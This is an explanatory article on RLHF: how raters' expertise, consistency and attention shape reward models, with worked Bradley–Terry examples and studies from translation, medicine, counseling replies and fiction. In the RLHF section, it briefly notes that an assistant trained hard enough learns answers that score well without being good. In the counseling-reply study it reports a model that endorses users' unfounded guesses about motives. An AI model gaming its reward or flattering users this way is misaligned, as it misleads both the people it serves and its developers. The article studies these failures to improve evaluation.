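# How Rater Expertise, Experience and Attention Change the Preferences AI Models Learn

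## How human judgments train a model, and how raters can differ

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human judgments of which answer is better. An assistant starts out as a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. At that stage, it may respond to a question with the kind of text that surrounds such questions on the web. Later stages train it to answer. In one of them, people choose between two answers to the same question, many thousands of times, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of answer they choose. Developers and public websites also use such choices to rank finished models.

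A rater is anyone, paid or unpaid, who records a judgment of a model's output. A physician and a bus driver who read the same two answers about a medicine may well choose different ones, and training will move the model towards the choices of whichever one the developer asked.

### From a pair of answers to a score

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. The developer first teaches the model to follow instructions by having it imitate good example answers. Next, the developer collects people's choices between responses and trains a second model to predict them. Finally, the developer trains the assistant to give responses that the second model predicts people would prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human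 Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct version to imitate.

The training data consists of preference pairs, each with one prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer the rater judged better. In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer explains that the atmosphere scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones, the other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff", and the rater picks the first. Some rating screens offer a finer scale, such as five points from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, but developers commonly reduce the result to a winner and a loser before training. Both answers may contain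 errors, and the label records only which one the rater found better.

From many such pairs the developer fits a reward model. This is usually a language model with its final layer swapped for one that puts out a single number, the score. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.8. The difference is 1.2, exp(−1.2) is about 0.30, and 1/1.30 is about 0.77, so the formula predicts that A will win 77 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102.0 and 100.8 would also give 77 in 100.

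Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For each pair, the training program computes the probability of the rater's choice and assigns a penalty equal to minus its natural logarithm. In the example, the penalty is 0.26 if the rater chose A and about 1.5 if the rater chose B, so less likely choices change the scores more. If 77 of every 100 raters choose A, the penalty is smallest when the difference in scores is 1.2. In this sense, reward scores express vote shares in other units. Raters seldom judge the same pair a hundred times, but the reward model works from features of the text, so it can extend the pattern to answers that nobody has rated.

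The last step uses that ability. The assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the reward model is imperfect, an assistant trained hard enough to raise its scores will find answers that score well without being good, so a penalty keeps it from moving too far from where it began. No person reads these answers, so if raters overlooked a kind of error, the scores don't penalize it either. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs, but it relies on the same formula and therefore the same assumptions.

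Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone. For mathematics and code, they also use training in which a program checks the model's answers. AI models now supply some of the preference labels that people used to supply, though companies do not publish the proportion. Human preferences still matter most for tasks where no program can check the answer.

The formula has no term for the rater. Liu and colleagues state explicitly that the standard model assumes every label comes from the same underlying preferences, whoever supplies it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) write in *The Expertise Problem* that RLHF methods assume a single human teacher, although developers have to ask many. If 60 raters in 100 choose A and 40 choose B, they could be two groups that are each quite sure of their choice, but the formula represents them as one person who wavers. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on correcting reward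 models for differences between raters, warns that a fit to this average person may match no actual individual. Collecting more pairs does not reveal the groups either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify which types of rater a pool contains; for that, raters have to rank three or more answers.

### Who the raters are

Some raters are crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Others are contractors whom a data company recruits and manages for the developer. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, the developer and the data company agree on written instructions, which are often long and full of corner cases, and the labels then arrive in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. The developer expects to discard much of the early batches while everyone is still working out what the instructions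 mean. Data companies also bring in domain experts, such as physicians, lawyers and translators, for questions that need them.

Users also judge answers. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked which they prefer. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one or a tie. Many assistants put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, which let users rate that answer but not compare it with another.

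Lambert reports that professional workforces now generate the data for the most popular models. Outsiders can see little of this work. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) compares AI rater workforces with those of companies that mark school and university tests. Test companies employ very large pools of raters, drill them on a common marking guide and keep many of them for years. AI rater pools may be smaller, less well trained and less motivated, so a few unusual raters could shift the results.

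People in the field often call anyone above the level of a crowd worker an "expert annotator", a term that does not distinguish between expertise, training, tenure and engagement. Expertise is professional knowledge of the answer's subject. Training is instruction in applying a developer's written guidelines. Tenure is how long, or how many times, the person has rated. Engagement is the attention and effort a rater puts into a judgment, and how readily they give feedback at all. A cardiologist on the first morning of a contract has expertise but no tenure. A contractor in their third year of rating has tenure and training but may know no medicine. A patient who presses thumbs-down because yesterday's advice did not work is engaged but has no expertise, training or tenure.

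In practice the four tend to vary together, which makes them hard to study. A developer that hires physicians is likely to pay them more than crowd workers and give them longer instructions and fewer items per hour. If the physicians' choices differ from the crowd workers', medical knowledge is only one possible reason.

### Four ways in which two raters can differ

Imagine that someone asks an assistant how much of a medicine to take. One answer is warm and long. It opens with sympathy, explains how the drug works, and gives a dose that is twice what it should be. The other answer is terse: one line, with the right dose. Let warmth and detail be worth 1 point to a rater and let a wrong dose cost 3. (The numbers are invented, but they make the differences easy to see.)

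**What they notice.** A physician spots the overdose in the warm answer, and so values that answer at 1 − 3 = −2 and the terse one at 0. With a difference of 2, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the physician will pick the terse answer 88% of the time. A lay rater who has exactly the same values but does not recognize the overdose values the warm answer at 1 and the terse one at 0, and so picks the terse answer only 27% of the time.

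**Preference weights.** A second physician also spots the error, but assumes that patients check the packet and worries more that a curt reply will discourage them from asking again. This physician gives warmth 2 points and subtracts only 1 for the wrong dose. The warm answer wins by 1, and the chance of picking the terse one is again 27%. This physician's choices therefore look the same as the lay rater's. If both learn the correct dose, the lay rater switches to the terse answer but the physician does not. A developer who sees only the choices cannot tell whether to correct a factual mistake or discuss a difference in values.

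**Consistency.** Raters do not always choose what they themselves think better. They get tired, misread, or click on the wrong side. Researchers capture this with a number β that multiplies the difference inside the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

The larger β is, the more closely the choices follow the scores. The first physician had a β of 1. At the end of a long shift it might be 0.25, which would lower the chance of picking the terse answer from 88% to 62%. At a β of zero, the physician would pick each answer half the time. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let β vary with the question as well as the rater, since a person can be more reliable on some subjects than on others.

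**Acceptance threshold.** Two physicians may agree that the terse answer is the better one but disagree about whether it is good enough. One gives it a thumbs-up because the dose is right, while the other gives it a thumbs-down because it lacks a warning about the daily maximum. Specialists in educational testing call this kind of strictness severity, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe severe raters as those who consistently give lower scores whatever the quality of the response. In their statistical model, the many-facet Rasch model, the log-odds that an answer gets the higher of two neighbouring marks equal its quality, minus the difficulty of the criterion, minus the rater's severity, minus a threshold for that step of the scale. If the other terms sum to 1, a rater with severity 0 gives the higher mark 73% of the time and a rater with severity 2 gives it 27% of the time.

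A rater's severity has little effect on a head-to-head choice, because the same rater judges both answers. It can matter when a developer builds preference pairs from separate ratings by different raters. Suppose a lenient physician would give the terse answer 4 out of 5 and the warm one 3, while a severe physician would give them 2 and 1. Both prefer the terse answer. But if the lenient physician rates only the warm answer and the severe physician rates only the terse one, the resulting pair favors the warm answer, 3 to 2.

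### Why only inconsistency averages out

If a developer collects 1,000 labels from physicians at the end of their shifts, each with a β of 0.25, about 620 will favour the terse answer, give or take 30. Tired physicians make mistakes in both directions, so the majority still favours the answer that rested physicians would choose. If the developer instead collects 1,000 labels from lay raters who cannot see the error, about 730 will favour the answer with the overdose. These raters all lack the same knowledge, so their errors favour the same answer, and collecting 100,000 labels would only make the developer more confident in it.

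Averaging does not remove the other differences either. Averaging preference weights produces a compromise, which sets a policy about whose taste counts but does not correct any errors. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes a mathematical result that when raters' preferences differ, a single reward model does not necessarily rank answers by their average value to people, even with unlimited labels. A pool's average acceptance threshold can also be stricter or laxer than that of the people who will use the model.

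Even differences in β affect what a reward model learns. The order of the two answers stays the same, but the difference between them shrinks. A reward model would learn a difference of 0.5 from the tired physicians, when their real difference is 2. If raters are careless about doses and careful about tone, the reward model will give doses less weight than any of those raters would. The order is also only sure to stay the same if the carelessness is random. If a rater always picks the longer answer to save time, the errors all favor longer answers and don't cancel out.

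Much of the technical literature treats ignorance and inconsistency as the same thing. Liu and colleagues, for instance, describe β as a measure of a rater's "reliability or expertise". But any positive β implies at least a 50% chance of choosing the better answer, so it cannot describe the lay rater in the example, whose chance is 27%. Methods that select raters by their β have the same limitation.

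### Measuring agreement

The simplest way to compare two raters is percent agreement, the share of items on which they give the same verdict. Its weakness is that it includes agreement by chance. If two raters each approve 95% of answers at random, without reading them, they will agree about 90% of the time.

Kappa, written κ, measures agreement after correcting for chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians sort 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If each had labelled recordings at random at those rates, their expected agreement would be 0.30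 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55, or 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. When preference pairs are shown in shuffled order, each rater picks the left-hand answer about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50% and κ is roughly twice the observed agreement minus 1.

Neither measure shows whether the raters are right. On a batch of pairs like the one about the medicine, two physicians with identical values and a β of 1 would agree on 79% of pairs, a κ of only 0.58, only because each sometimes makes a mistake. Two lay raters who miss the wrong dose but are very consistent, with a β of 4, would agree on 96% of pairs, a κ of 0.93, and each would pick the overdose 98% of the time.

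## Errors that experts catch and lay raters miss

The lay rater in the medicine example tended to choose the answer with the overdose because an error that raters don't notice doesn't lower their opinion of an answer. When raters can't tell which of two answers is accurate, they choose based on what they can see, such as tone, length, clarity and the number of references.

In most pools, some raters will notice a given error and others won't. With the invented numbers from the example, the correct answer gets 88% of the votes from raters who notice the overdose and 27% from those who miss it. If 60% of the pool notices it, the correct answer gets about 64% of all votes. If fewer than about 38% notice it, the answer with the overdose gets most of the votes.

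Raters who cannot judge accuracy tend to rely on signs that usually accompany it. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged language models' answers over three rounds and took dense text and many references as marks of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They missed factual errors in the dense text. The habit makes some sense with human authors, who usually have to do some reading before citing ten sources, but a language model can produce a long, well-referenced wrong answer as easily as a right one.

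A fluent explanation can also persuade lay people to accept a wrong answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an August 2026 study in which nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with the help of an AI tool. When the tool was right, its plain-language explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13%. When it was wrong, they lowered it by about 21%. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the advice was bad, while medical students deferred to such advice more than experienced physicians did. Orson Xu, who led the study, explains that an expert can check an explanation against existing knowledge, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. A lay rater comparing two answers about a rash is in much the same position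 as that less experienced person.

### What crowd workers missed in translations

Machine translation researchers faced this problem before chatbots were common. They regularly rank competing translation programs, and crowd workers cost much less than professional translators. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested how much the ranking depended on who did the rating. They used news articles from a 2020 translation competition, with 1,418 segments translated from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English, and compared ten translations of each text. People wrote three of the German translations and two of the English ones, and machines produced the rest.

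The team collected three new sets of judgments. Crowd workers scored each segment from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar), and six professional translators used the same scale. Six other professionals used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), marking up to five errors in each segment, with the type and severity of each, instead of giving an overall score. A major error added 5 points, a minor error 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyze received 25 points. A lower total means a better translation.

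These are some of the averages that Freitag and colleagues obtained for German:

| Translation | Crowd workers (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | Error points from professionals (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human P (a free paraphrase) | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Weakest machine | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

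Crowd workers rated the best human translation 0.20 points above the best machine translation, while professionals using the same scale rated it 1.21 points above. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers ranked a machine first and one of the two human translations seventh. The professionals ranked both human translations above every machine, whether they scored segments or marked errors. The machine that the crowd workers ranked first came seventh when ranked by the professionals' error counts.

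The competition's official ranking did worse. Its correlation with the error counts was low for German and negative for English, where translations ranked higher on one list tended to rank lower on the other. Expertise explains only part of this. The official raters for German were a mixture of researchers and translators, while those for English were crowd workers who compared each translation with a human reference in English rather than with the Chinese source. The two groups that used the 0–6 scale give a cleaner comparison.

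The types of error help explain why the crowd saw so little difference. Mistranslations accounted for most of the major errors. In German, the machines lost 4.3 times as many points as the human translators for mistranslation, but only 2.1 times as many for fluency. A reader can notice clumsy German without looking at the English, but has to read both closely to notice that a fluent sentence is mistranslated.

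Missed errors don't fully explain the crowd's scores. Crowd workers who click without reading would also bring all ten averages closer together. The crowd also rated Human P, which linguists wrote by rephrasing an existing translation as freely as they could, below the best machine translation, while the professionals rated it above all the machine translations. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easy to check. If so, the crowd marked down a sound translation for an error it did not contain.

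Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) had already found a similar pattern in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, which re-examined Microsoft's claim that its Chinese-to-English system matched human translators. Microsoft's evidence came from bilingual crowd workers who scored sentences in isolation. About half of those sentences had been translated into Chinese from English, which made them easier for a machine to translate back.

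Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual researchers without translation qualifications to rank three translations of each sentence, one by a human, one by Microsoft's system and one by Google's. The raters also saw the neighboring sentences. On text first written in Chinese, the human translation scored 2.2 and Microsoft's 1.2 in the professionals' rankings, a statistically significant difference. In the researchers' rankings, the scores were 1.3 and 0.9, and the difference was not significant even though the researchers supplied more judgments. The professionals also agreed with each other more (κ of 0.25 against 0.13), although both figures are low.

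The professionals did not always favor human translations. One of Microsoft's human translations left out the word "loft" and turned the makeover of an apartment into the makeover of a building. Both professionals and two of the researchers ranked it below Microsoft's machine translation, while the third researcher rated the two equally good. Toral and colleagues had only five raters and one language direction, and they caution against reading too much into the result. It matters mainly because the much larger study by Freitag and colleagues found a similar pattern three years later.

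### Agreement that sounds like support

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined replies to people in distress for a flaw subtler than a mistranslation, which most people would recognize once someone pointed it out. Suppose someone writes that a friend has cancelled dinner again. A reply can comfort them (which the paper calls soothing), suggest another explanation (reframing), or agree that the friend obviously doesn't care about them (endorsing). An endorsing reply treats the user's guess about motives or outcomes as fact, sides with the user's moral judgment, or heightens the emotion. Such a reply may reinforce a mistaken view of events, but the study did not follow users to see whether it does.

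In one study, GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts in three ways: with no special instruction, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. In both roles, the model soothed more than it did by default. It also endorsed more and reframed less as a friend, but endorsed less and reframed more as a therapist.

Two raters from a university's professional counseling program then marked these behaviors in 60 of the replies, without knowing which role had produced them. Later, 94 American adults used a lay version of the same checklist on 90 replies, including those 60, with about three people judging each reply. Both trained raters had found endorsement in 30 instances, and the lay majority found it in 18 of these (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). Where both trained raters had found no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. This specificity suggests that the lay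 raters were cautious and not just guessing.

Soothing was easier for lay raters to spot. Majorities of lay raters identified 86% of the instances the trained raters confirmed, but they also reported soothing in 41% of the cases where the trained raters found none.

The lay raters also scored each reply for helpfulness, from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. The difference between friend and therapist was well within the half-point margin the researchers had chosen in advance as too small to matter.

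The 60% figure depends on an unreliable reference. The two trained raters agreed on endorsement with a κ of only 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). Both of them noticed all 30 instances, so these were probably among the clearer ones, but a third clinician would likely have missed some too, and a study with only two trained raters can't show how many. The average of the lay ratings agreed with the average of the trained ratings at a κ of 0.41, about as well as the trained raters agreed with each other. That comparison favors the lay raters because averaging removes much of the individual noise.

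The missed instances are stronger evidence of a blind spot than the similar helpfulness scores. Across the full set of replies, the friend role agreed with a user's guesses about motives or outcomes 13 percentage points more often than the therapist role. Even if every rater had noticed each case and taken off a full point, this would have lowered the friend role's average by only 0.13 points relative to the therapist role's. The gap in agreement may have been wider in the rated sample, because the researchers deliberately included replies with more endorsement than usual, but a half-point difference in helpfulness scores was still unlikely.

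Some raters may also have noticed the endorsement and liked it. Chi and colleagues accept that it can be appropriate, for example when someone has been treated unfairly. A rater who wants a friend to take their side weighs the qualities of a response differently than a clinician does, much as lay readers and experts can disagree about a short story that contains no errors. To test whether raters missed the endorsement or liked it, a researcher could compare the helpfulness scores of raters who noticed it with those of raters who did not.

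### Medical answers

Errors are clearer in medicine, but the most direct comparison of physicians and lay people is very small. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2025 each answer the same 30 questions from an online medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the average ratings for two of the physicians' criteria and all three of the lay people's.

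| Criterion | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Lay people: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that physicians separated the models while lay people rated them about equally well. This is true of the lay scores for trustworthiness, which are nearly level, but not of those for actionability (whether the answer gives clear steps to take). On actionability, lay people ranked the models in the same order as physicians did, and the gap between first and last was 0.71, larger than the physicians' gap for accuracy. Lay people also found the model that physicians rated most complete the hardest to understand.

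The physicians' widest gap was for completeness, and omissions are particularly hard for lay raters to see. A suspicious reader can look up a wrong statement, but will notice a missing warning only if they already know it belongs there. The physicians flagged an outright invention in only 1 of their 450 ratings.

The two groups rated different qualities, so the study cannot show that lay people would have scored accuracy differently. Five physicians are also too few to represent their profession. Each rated 90 answers, so the averages are fairly precise for those five, but another five might have scored differently. The lay raters were about 25 years old on average, and half were still working towards a bachelor's degree. The result is consistent with lay people missing some errors, but it is not enough to establish that they do.

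*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, gives firmer support. It showed 300 non-experts medical answers written by either a doctor or a language model. Physicians had already sorted the model's answers by accuracy. According to the published version, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, participants rated the model's accurate answers above the doctors' for validity, trustworthiness and completeness, and its inaccurate answers about the same as the doctors'. Accuracy, or something that went with it, therefore seems to have raised the model's ratings, but an answer that physicians considered inaccurate could still score as well as a doctor's.

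### Where experts and lay raters agree

Several studies have found that experts and lay people agree. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected questions posted on a public forum, along with replies from licensed therapists, and had ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama answer the same questions. Then 150 ordinary users and 23 licensed therapists each rated a therapist's reply and a model's reply to three of the questions, without being told that a model might be involved.

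Both groups rated the models' replies higher, finding them clearer, more supportive and more respectful, and the therapists also found them more professionally acceptable. The users' preference was strong on every measure, but the therapists' was less certain, with only 3 of their 18 comparisons passing the strict threshold that the researchers set to allow for running so many tests. About a quarter of the therapists said they would recommend such models for general information, but 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend them for the kind of advice a patient gets in therapy.

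This result challenges the hidden-error account less than it first appears to. Wang and colleagues had checked beforehand that none of the replies contained harmful content, so the therapists had fewer serious errors to catch. Most of the questions concerned qualities that anyone can judge, such as clarity and respect. The replies written by therapists were forum posts, which may have been worse than what those therapists would say to a patient. Still, the study shows that professional training does not automatically make a rater prefer professional work. The models' replies were much longer, and the therapists may have responded to that just as the users did.

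*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for everyday advice. Teachers, counselors, fitness coaches and other professionals ranked advice from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the replies that Reddit users had voted highest, and the models' lead grew when the question was about long-term benefit. The researchers call these raters experts but concede that the word may not strictly apply. No lay group judged the same pairs, so the study cannot show whether ordinary users would have disagreed.

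Experts can miss errors too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without help from a language model. When a physician was right unaided and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer about 65% of the time. They did so 92% of the time when the wrong advice had no supporting citation and 35% of the time when it had one. The researchers did not assign citations at random, so differences between the questions may account for some of that drop. Still, the result suggests that physicians can take references as a sign of quality, as the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* did.

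In the skin study that Columbia DBMI describes, physicians deferred more to the AI tool when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Raters normally work in that order too, reading the model's answer before judging it. A developer could ask physicians to write down what a good answer should contain before showing them any answers.

### When the gap closes

Lay raters do well when the differences are large. In the study by Toral and colleagues, both professionals and non-professionals rated Google's translations far below the other two. In the German comparison by Freitag and colleagues, both crowd workers and professionals ranked the same two machine translation systems in the bottom two. Freitag and colleagues note that inexperienced raters can give a useful signal when translations are poor, but that this signal may get lost as quality improves. The same probably applies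 to chatbots. As models stop making obvious mistakes, a larger share of the remaining ones will be those only an expert would notice. Training on human choices can also make errors harder to spot.

The gap between expert and lay raters should also narrow when the facts can be looked up, provided that the lay rater looks them up. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes how domain experts judged a system that answered questions about scholarly papers. One expert checked the paper to see whether the system had referred to the right sections and whether its information came from the main text or a figure. Experts also paid close attention to numbers, and most preferred that the system admit it lacked the information rather than give an unreliable answer. A lay rater could do some of this without knowing the subject.

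However, giving lay raters a correct answer is not always enough. The crowd workers who produced the official Chinese-to-English ranking had a human translation to compare against, and their ranking still contradicted the professionals' ranking. A sentence has many good translations, so a difference from the reference is not necessarily an error. A reference is likely to help more with facts such as a maximum daily dose, where a different number is usually wrong.

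More time can help raters who know enough to recognize an error they missed, but rereading an answer will not reveal an overdose to someone who does not know the correct dose. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), professional translators reviewed errors that they, a colleague or an automatic system had already marked in a translation. This second pass produced better annotations, so even professionals overlook things the first time. The study does not show whether a second pass would help lay raters much, because all its raters did such work regularly.

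Asking raters to mark errors has a similar limit. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had raters highlight the faulty parts of a translation, note how serious each fault was, and then give an overall score. Across 12 translation systems and one human translator, this matched the quality of full MQM analysis, was faster and cheaper, and did not require specialists in classifying errors. But the raters still had to be able to recognize a bad translation. Chi and colleagues gave lay raters a list of behaviors and asked about each one separately, and the majority still missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement.

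## Differences of taste between expert and lay readers

Expert and lay raters can also choose different answers because they notice the same qualities but weigh them differently. The physician in the medicine example, for instance, saw the wrong dose and still chose the warmer reply. Creative writing is the clearest test of this, because if a novelist and an accountant prefer different versions of a scene, the accountant has probably not overlooked a fact that would change the choice.

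### Two groups read the same excerpts

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) directly compares the preferences of expert and lay readers. In the study, people and language models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Junot Díaz. Each person or model received 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed plot outline. Competing excerpts therefore described the same events and differed mainly in their prose.

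Twenty-eight people from leading American graduate writing programs, nearly all of them holding or studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), wrote the 150 human excerpts, three for each author. Three models released in 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote 50 each. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) separately for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works except the passage to be imitated. They then compared each fine-tuned model's excerpt with the three human excerpts for that author.

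The same 28 writers then served as expert judges, but never judged their own work. The lay raters were 516 general readers from the United States and Britain, all with college degrees, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Nobody was told that AI had written any of the excerpts. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair, which produced 10,920 judgments. Half were about writing quality and half were about which excerpt came closer to the author's own style.

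These are the results for writing quality:

| AI excerpts | Judges | Odds ratio (above 1 favors AI) | Chance of choosing the AI excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Writers | 0.13 | 27% |
| Prompted | General readers | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Writers | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios are easy to misread. A ratio of 5.42 looks like odds of 5.42 to 1 for the AI excerpt, which would mean 84 choices in 100, but the actual figure is 70. The statistical model used each judgment twice, once as a result for the AI excerpt and once as the opposite result for the human one, and the ratio divides the first excerpt's odds by the second's. If readers choose the AI excerpt 70 times in 100, its odds are 70/30, or 2.33. The human excerpt's odds are 30/70, or 0.43. Dividing one by the other gives 5.4. The odds ratio (OR) is therefore the square of the ordinary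 odds, and recovering the probability p takes a square root:

OR = (p/(1 − p))², so p = √OR/(1 + √OR)

For the writers under prompting, the odds ratio before rounding was 0.133. Its square root, about 0.365, is the odds of their choosing the AI text, which converts to a probability of 0.27 (0.365/1.365). The probabilities that Chakrabarty and colleagues report separately agree with this conversion. Under prompting, they average 0.27 for writers and 0.57 for general readers across the three models, and after fine-tuning they are 0.58 and 0.70. Chakrabarty and colleagues also describe the writers' preference for human text under prompting as six- to eight-fold, but in ordinary odds it was a little under three to one.

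*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports on the same writers and a smaller group of 131 lay judges. It gives a higher figure for experts, with the human excerpt winning a majority among three writers in 82.7% of cases. If three independent judges each choose the human text 73% of the time, it will win a majority about 82% of the time, so the two results are compatible.

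When judging style, the writers chose excerpts from prompted AI models about 29% of the time, while general readers chose them about half the time. After the models were fine-tuned, the writers chose the AI excerpts 74% of the time and general readers 80%.

### Are lay readers just inconsistent?

General readers barely agreed with each other. In the prompting condition, their κ was 0.08 for quality and 0.10 for style, so two of them judging the same pair would have agreed only about 55% of the time. The writers' κ was 0.41 for quality and 0.58 for style. A skeptic could argue that the general readers have no distinct taste and are careless judges, so a developer can learn very little from their choices.

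Carelessness alone can't explain these results. If the general readers had shared the writers' preferences but chosen less consistently (a lower β), they would have picked the AI excerpts between 27% and 50% of the time. They picked them 57% of the time (95% confidence interval roughly 55% to 59%). The difference was largest for GPT-4o, whose excerpts won 19% of the writers' choices and 62% of the general readers'.

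Readers can have a clear average preference even when κ is low, because κ depends on whether they agree about which pairs are exceptions to that preference. If 57% of readers chose the AI text on every pair, any two readers would agree 51% of the time. That is the rate expected by chance, so κ would be zero. Over thousands of judgments, the overall preference for AI text would still be clear.

The low κ may arise because some readers chose without much thought, while others had firm but different tastes, with one enjoying long sentences and another hating them. Asking people to judge the same pairs again a month later would help separate these explanations, since careless readers would often contradict themselves and readers with firm tastes would mostly repeat their choices.

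Some evidence suggests that carelessness is only part of the explanation. Chakrabarty and colleagues required written reasons, and excluded people who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their reasons. The general readers' κ also rose to 0.26 when they judged whether the human or fine-tuned excerpt was closer to the original author's style, so they could agree more when the difference was plain enough. Chakrabarty and colleagues also report a similar lean in a March 2026 *New York Times* quiz, in which 54% of more than 86,000 participants preferred the AI-generated text.

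Carelessness that biases choices in one direction is harder to rule out. A hurried reader may choose whichever excerpt is easier to read, and the result would look the same as a preference for easy prose. The writers received $75 for ten quality comparisons, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour. Unless the ten comparisons took five hours or more, the writers had better pay as well as more training, and so perhaps more reason to read closely. The study shows that the two groups preferred different texts, but not how the general readers would have chosen with the writers' pay and plenty of time.

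Experts also differ in taste among themselves. In Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues' (2025) *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?*, five literature professors rated six very short stories by human authors. They scored each story's credibility from 1 to 5, and the standard deviation was 1.7 or 1.8 points for four of the six, close to the maximum for a scale that short. The 28 writers may have agreed more partly because their schooling was similar. They were all between 25 and 35 and came from a handful of American programs.

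### What each group says it values

Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges, in the written reasons for their choices, most often praised writing that flowed well, was well organized or was easy to follow. They called passages moving or beautiful but seldom explained how the author achieved the effect. Experts wrote longer justifications (126 words on average, against 79 for lay judges) and paid more attention to the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, and whether an image served the theme.

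In some cases, both kinds of reader noticed the same feature but disagreed about its value. One pair of excerpts imitated Tony Tulathimutte, an American novelist whose style is dense, profane and heavily influenced by the internet, in a scene about a man who comes out as gay in an email to everyone he knows. A writer preferred the fine-tuned model's version because its odd narrative voice let the character's humor through. A lay judge found that version's conversational style hard to follow, had to reread it, and preferred the simpler excerpt, which a person had written. Another lay judge, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, complained of unbearably long sentences. Wallace is famous for long sentences, so a reader who knows his work could see them as a sign of successful imitation.

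In the Tulathimutte example, the expert chose the AI's text and the lay judge chose the person's, each for reasons typical of their group. This also shows that "experts like human writing and lay readers like AI writing" is a poor summary.

Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier study in which lay readers preferred AI-generated poems to poems by famous poets. About 90% of those readers rarely read poetry, and the critics suspect that they favored poems that were easy to understand on first reading. Even if they did, this is a matter of taste and does not show that they made a mistake. Someone who wants a birthday poem, for example, may have good reason to value immediate clarity. Whether an expert's taste should count for more is a separate question.

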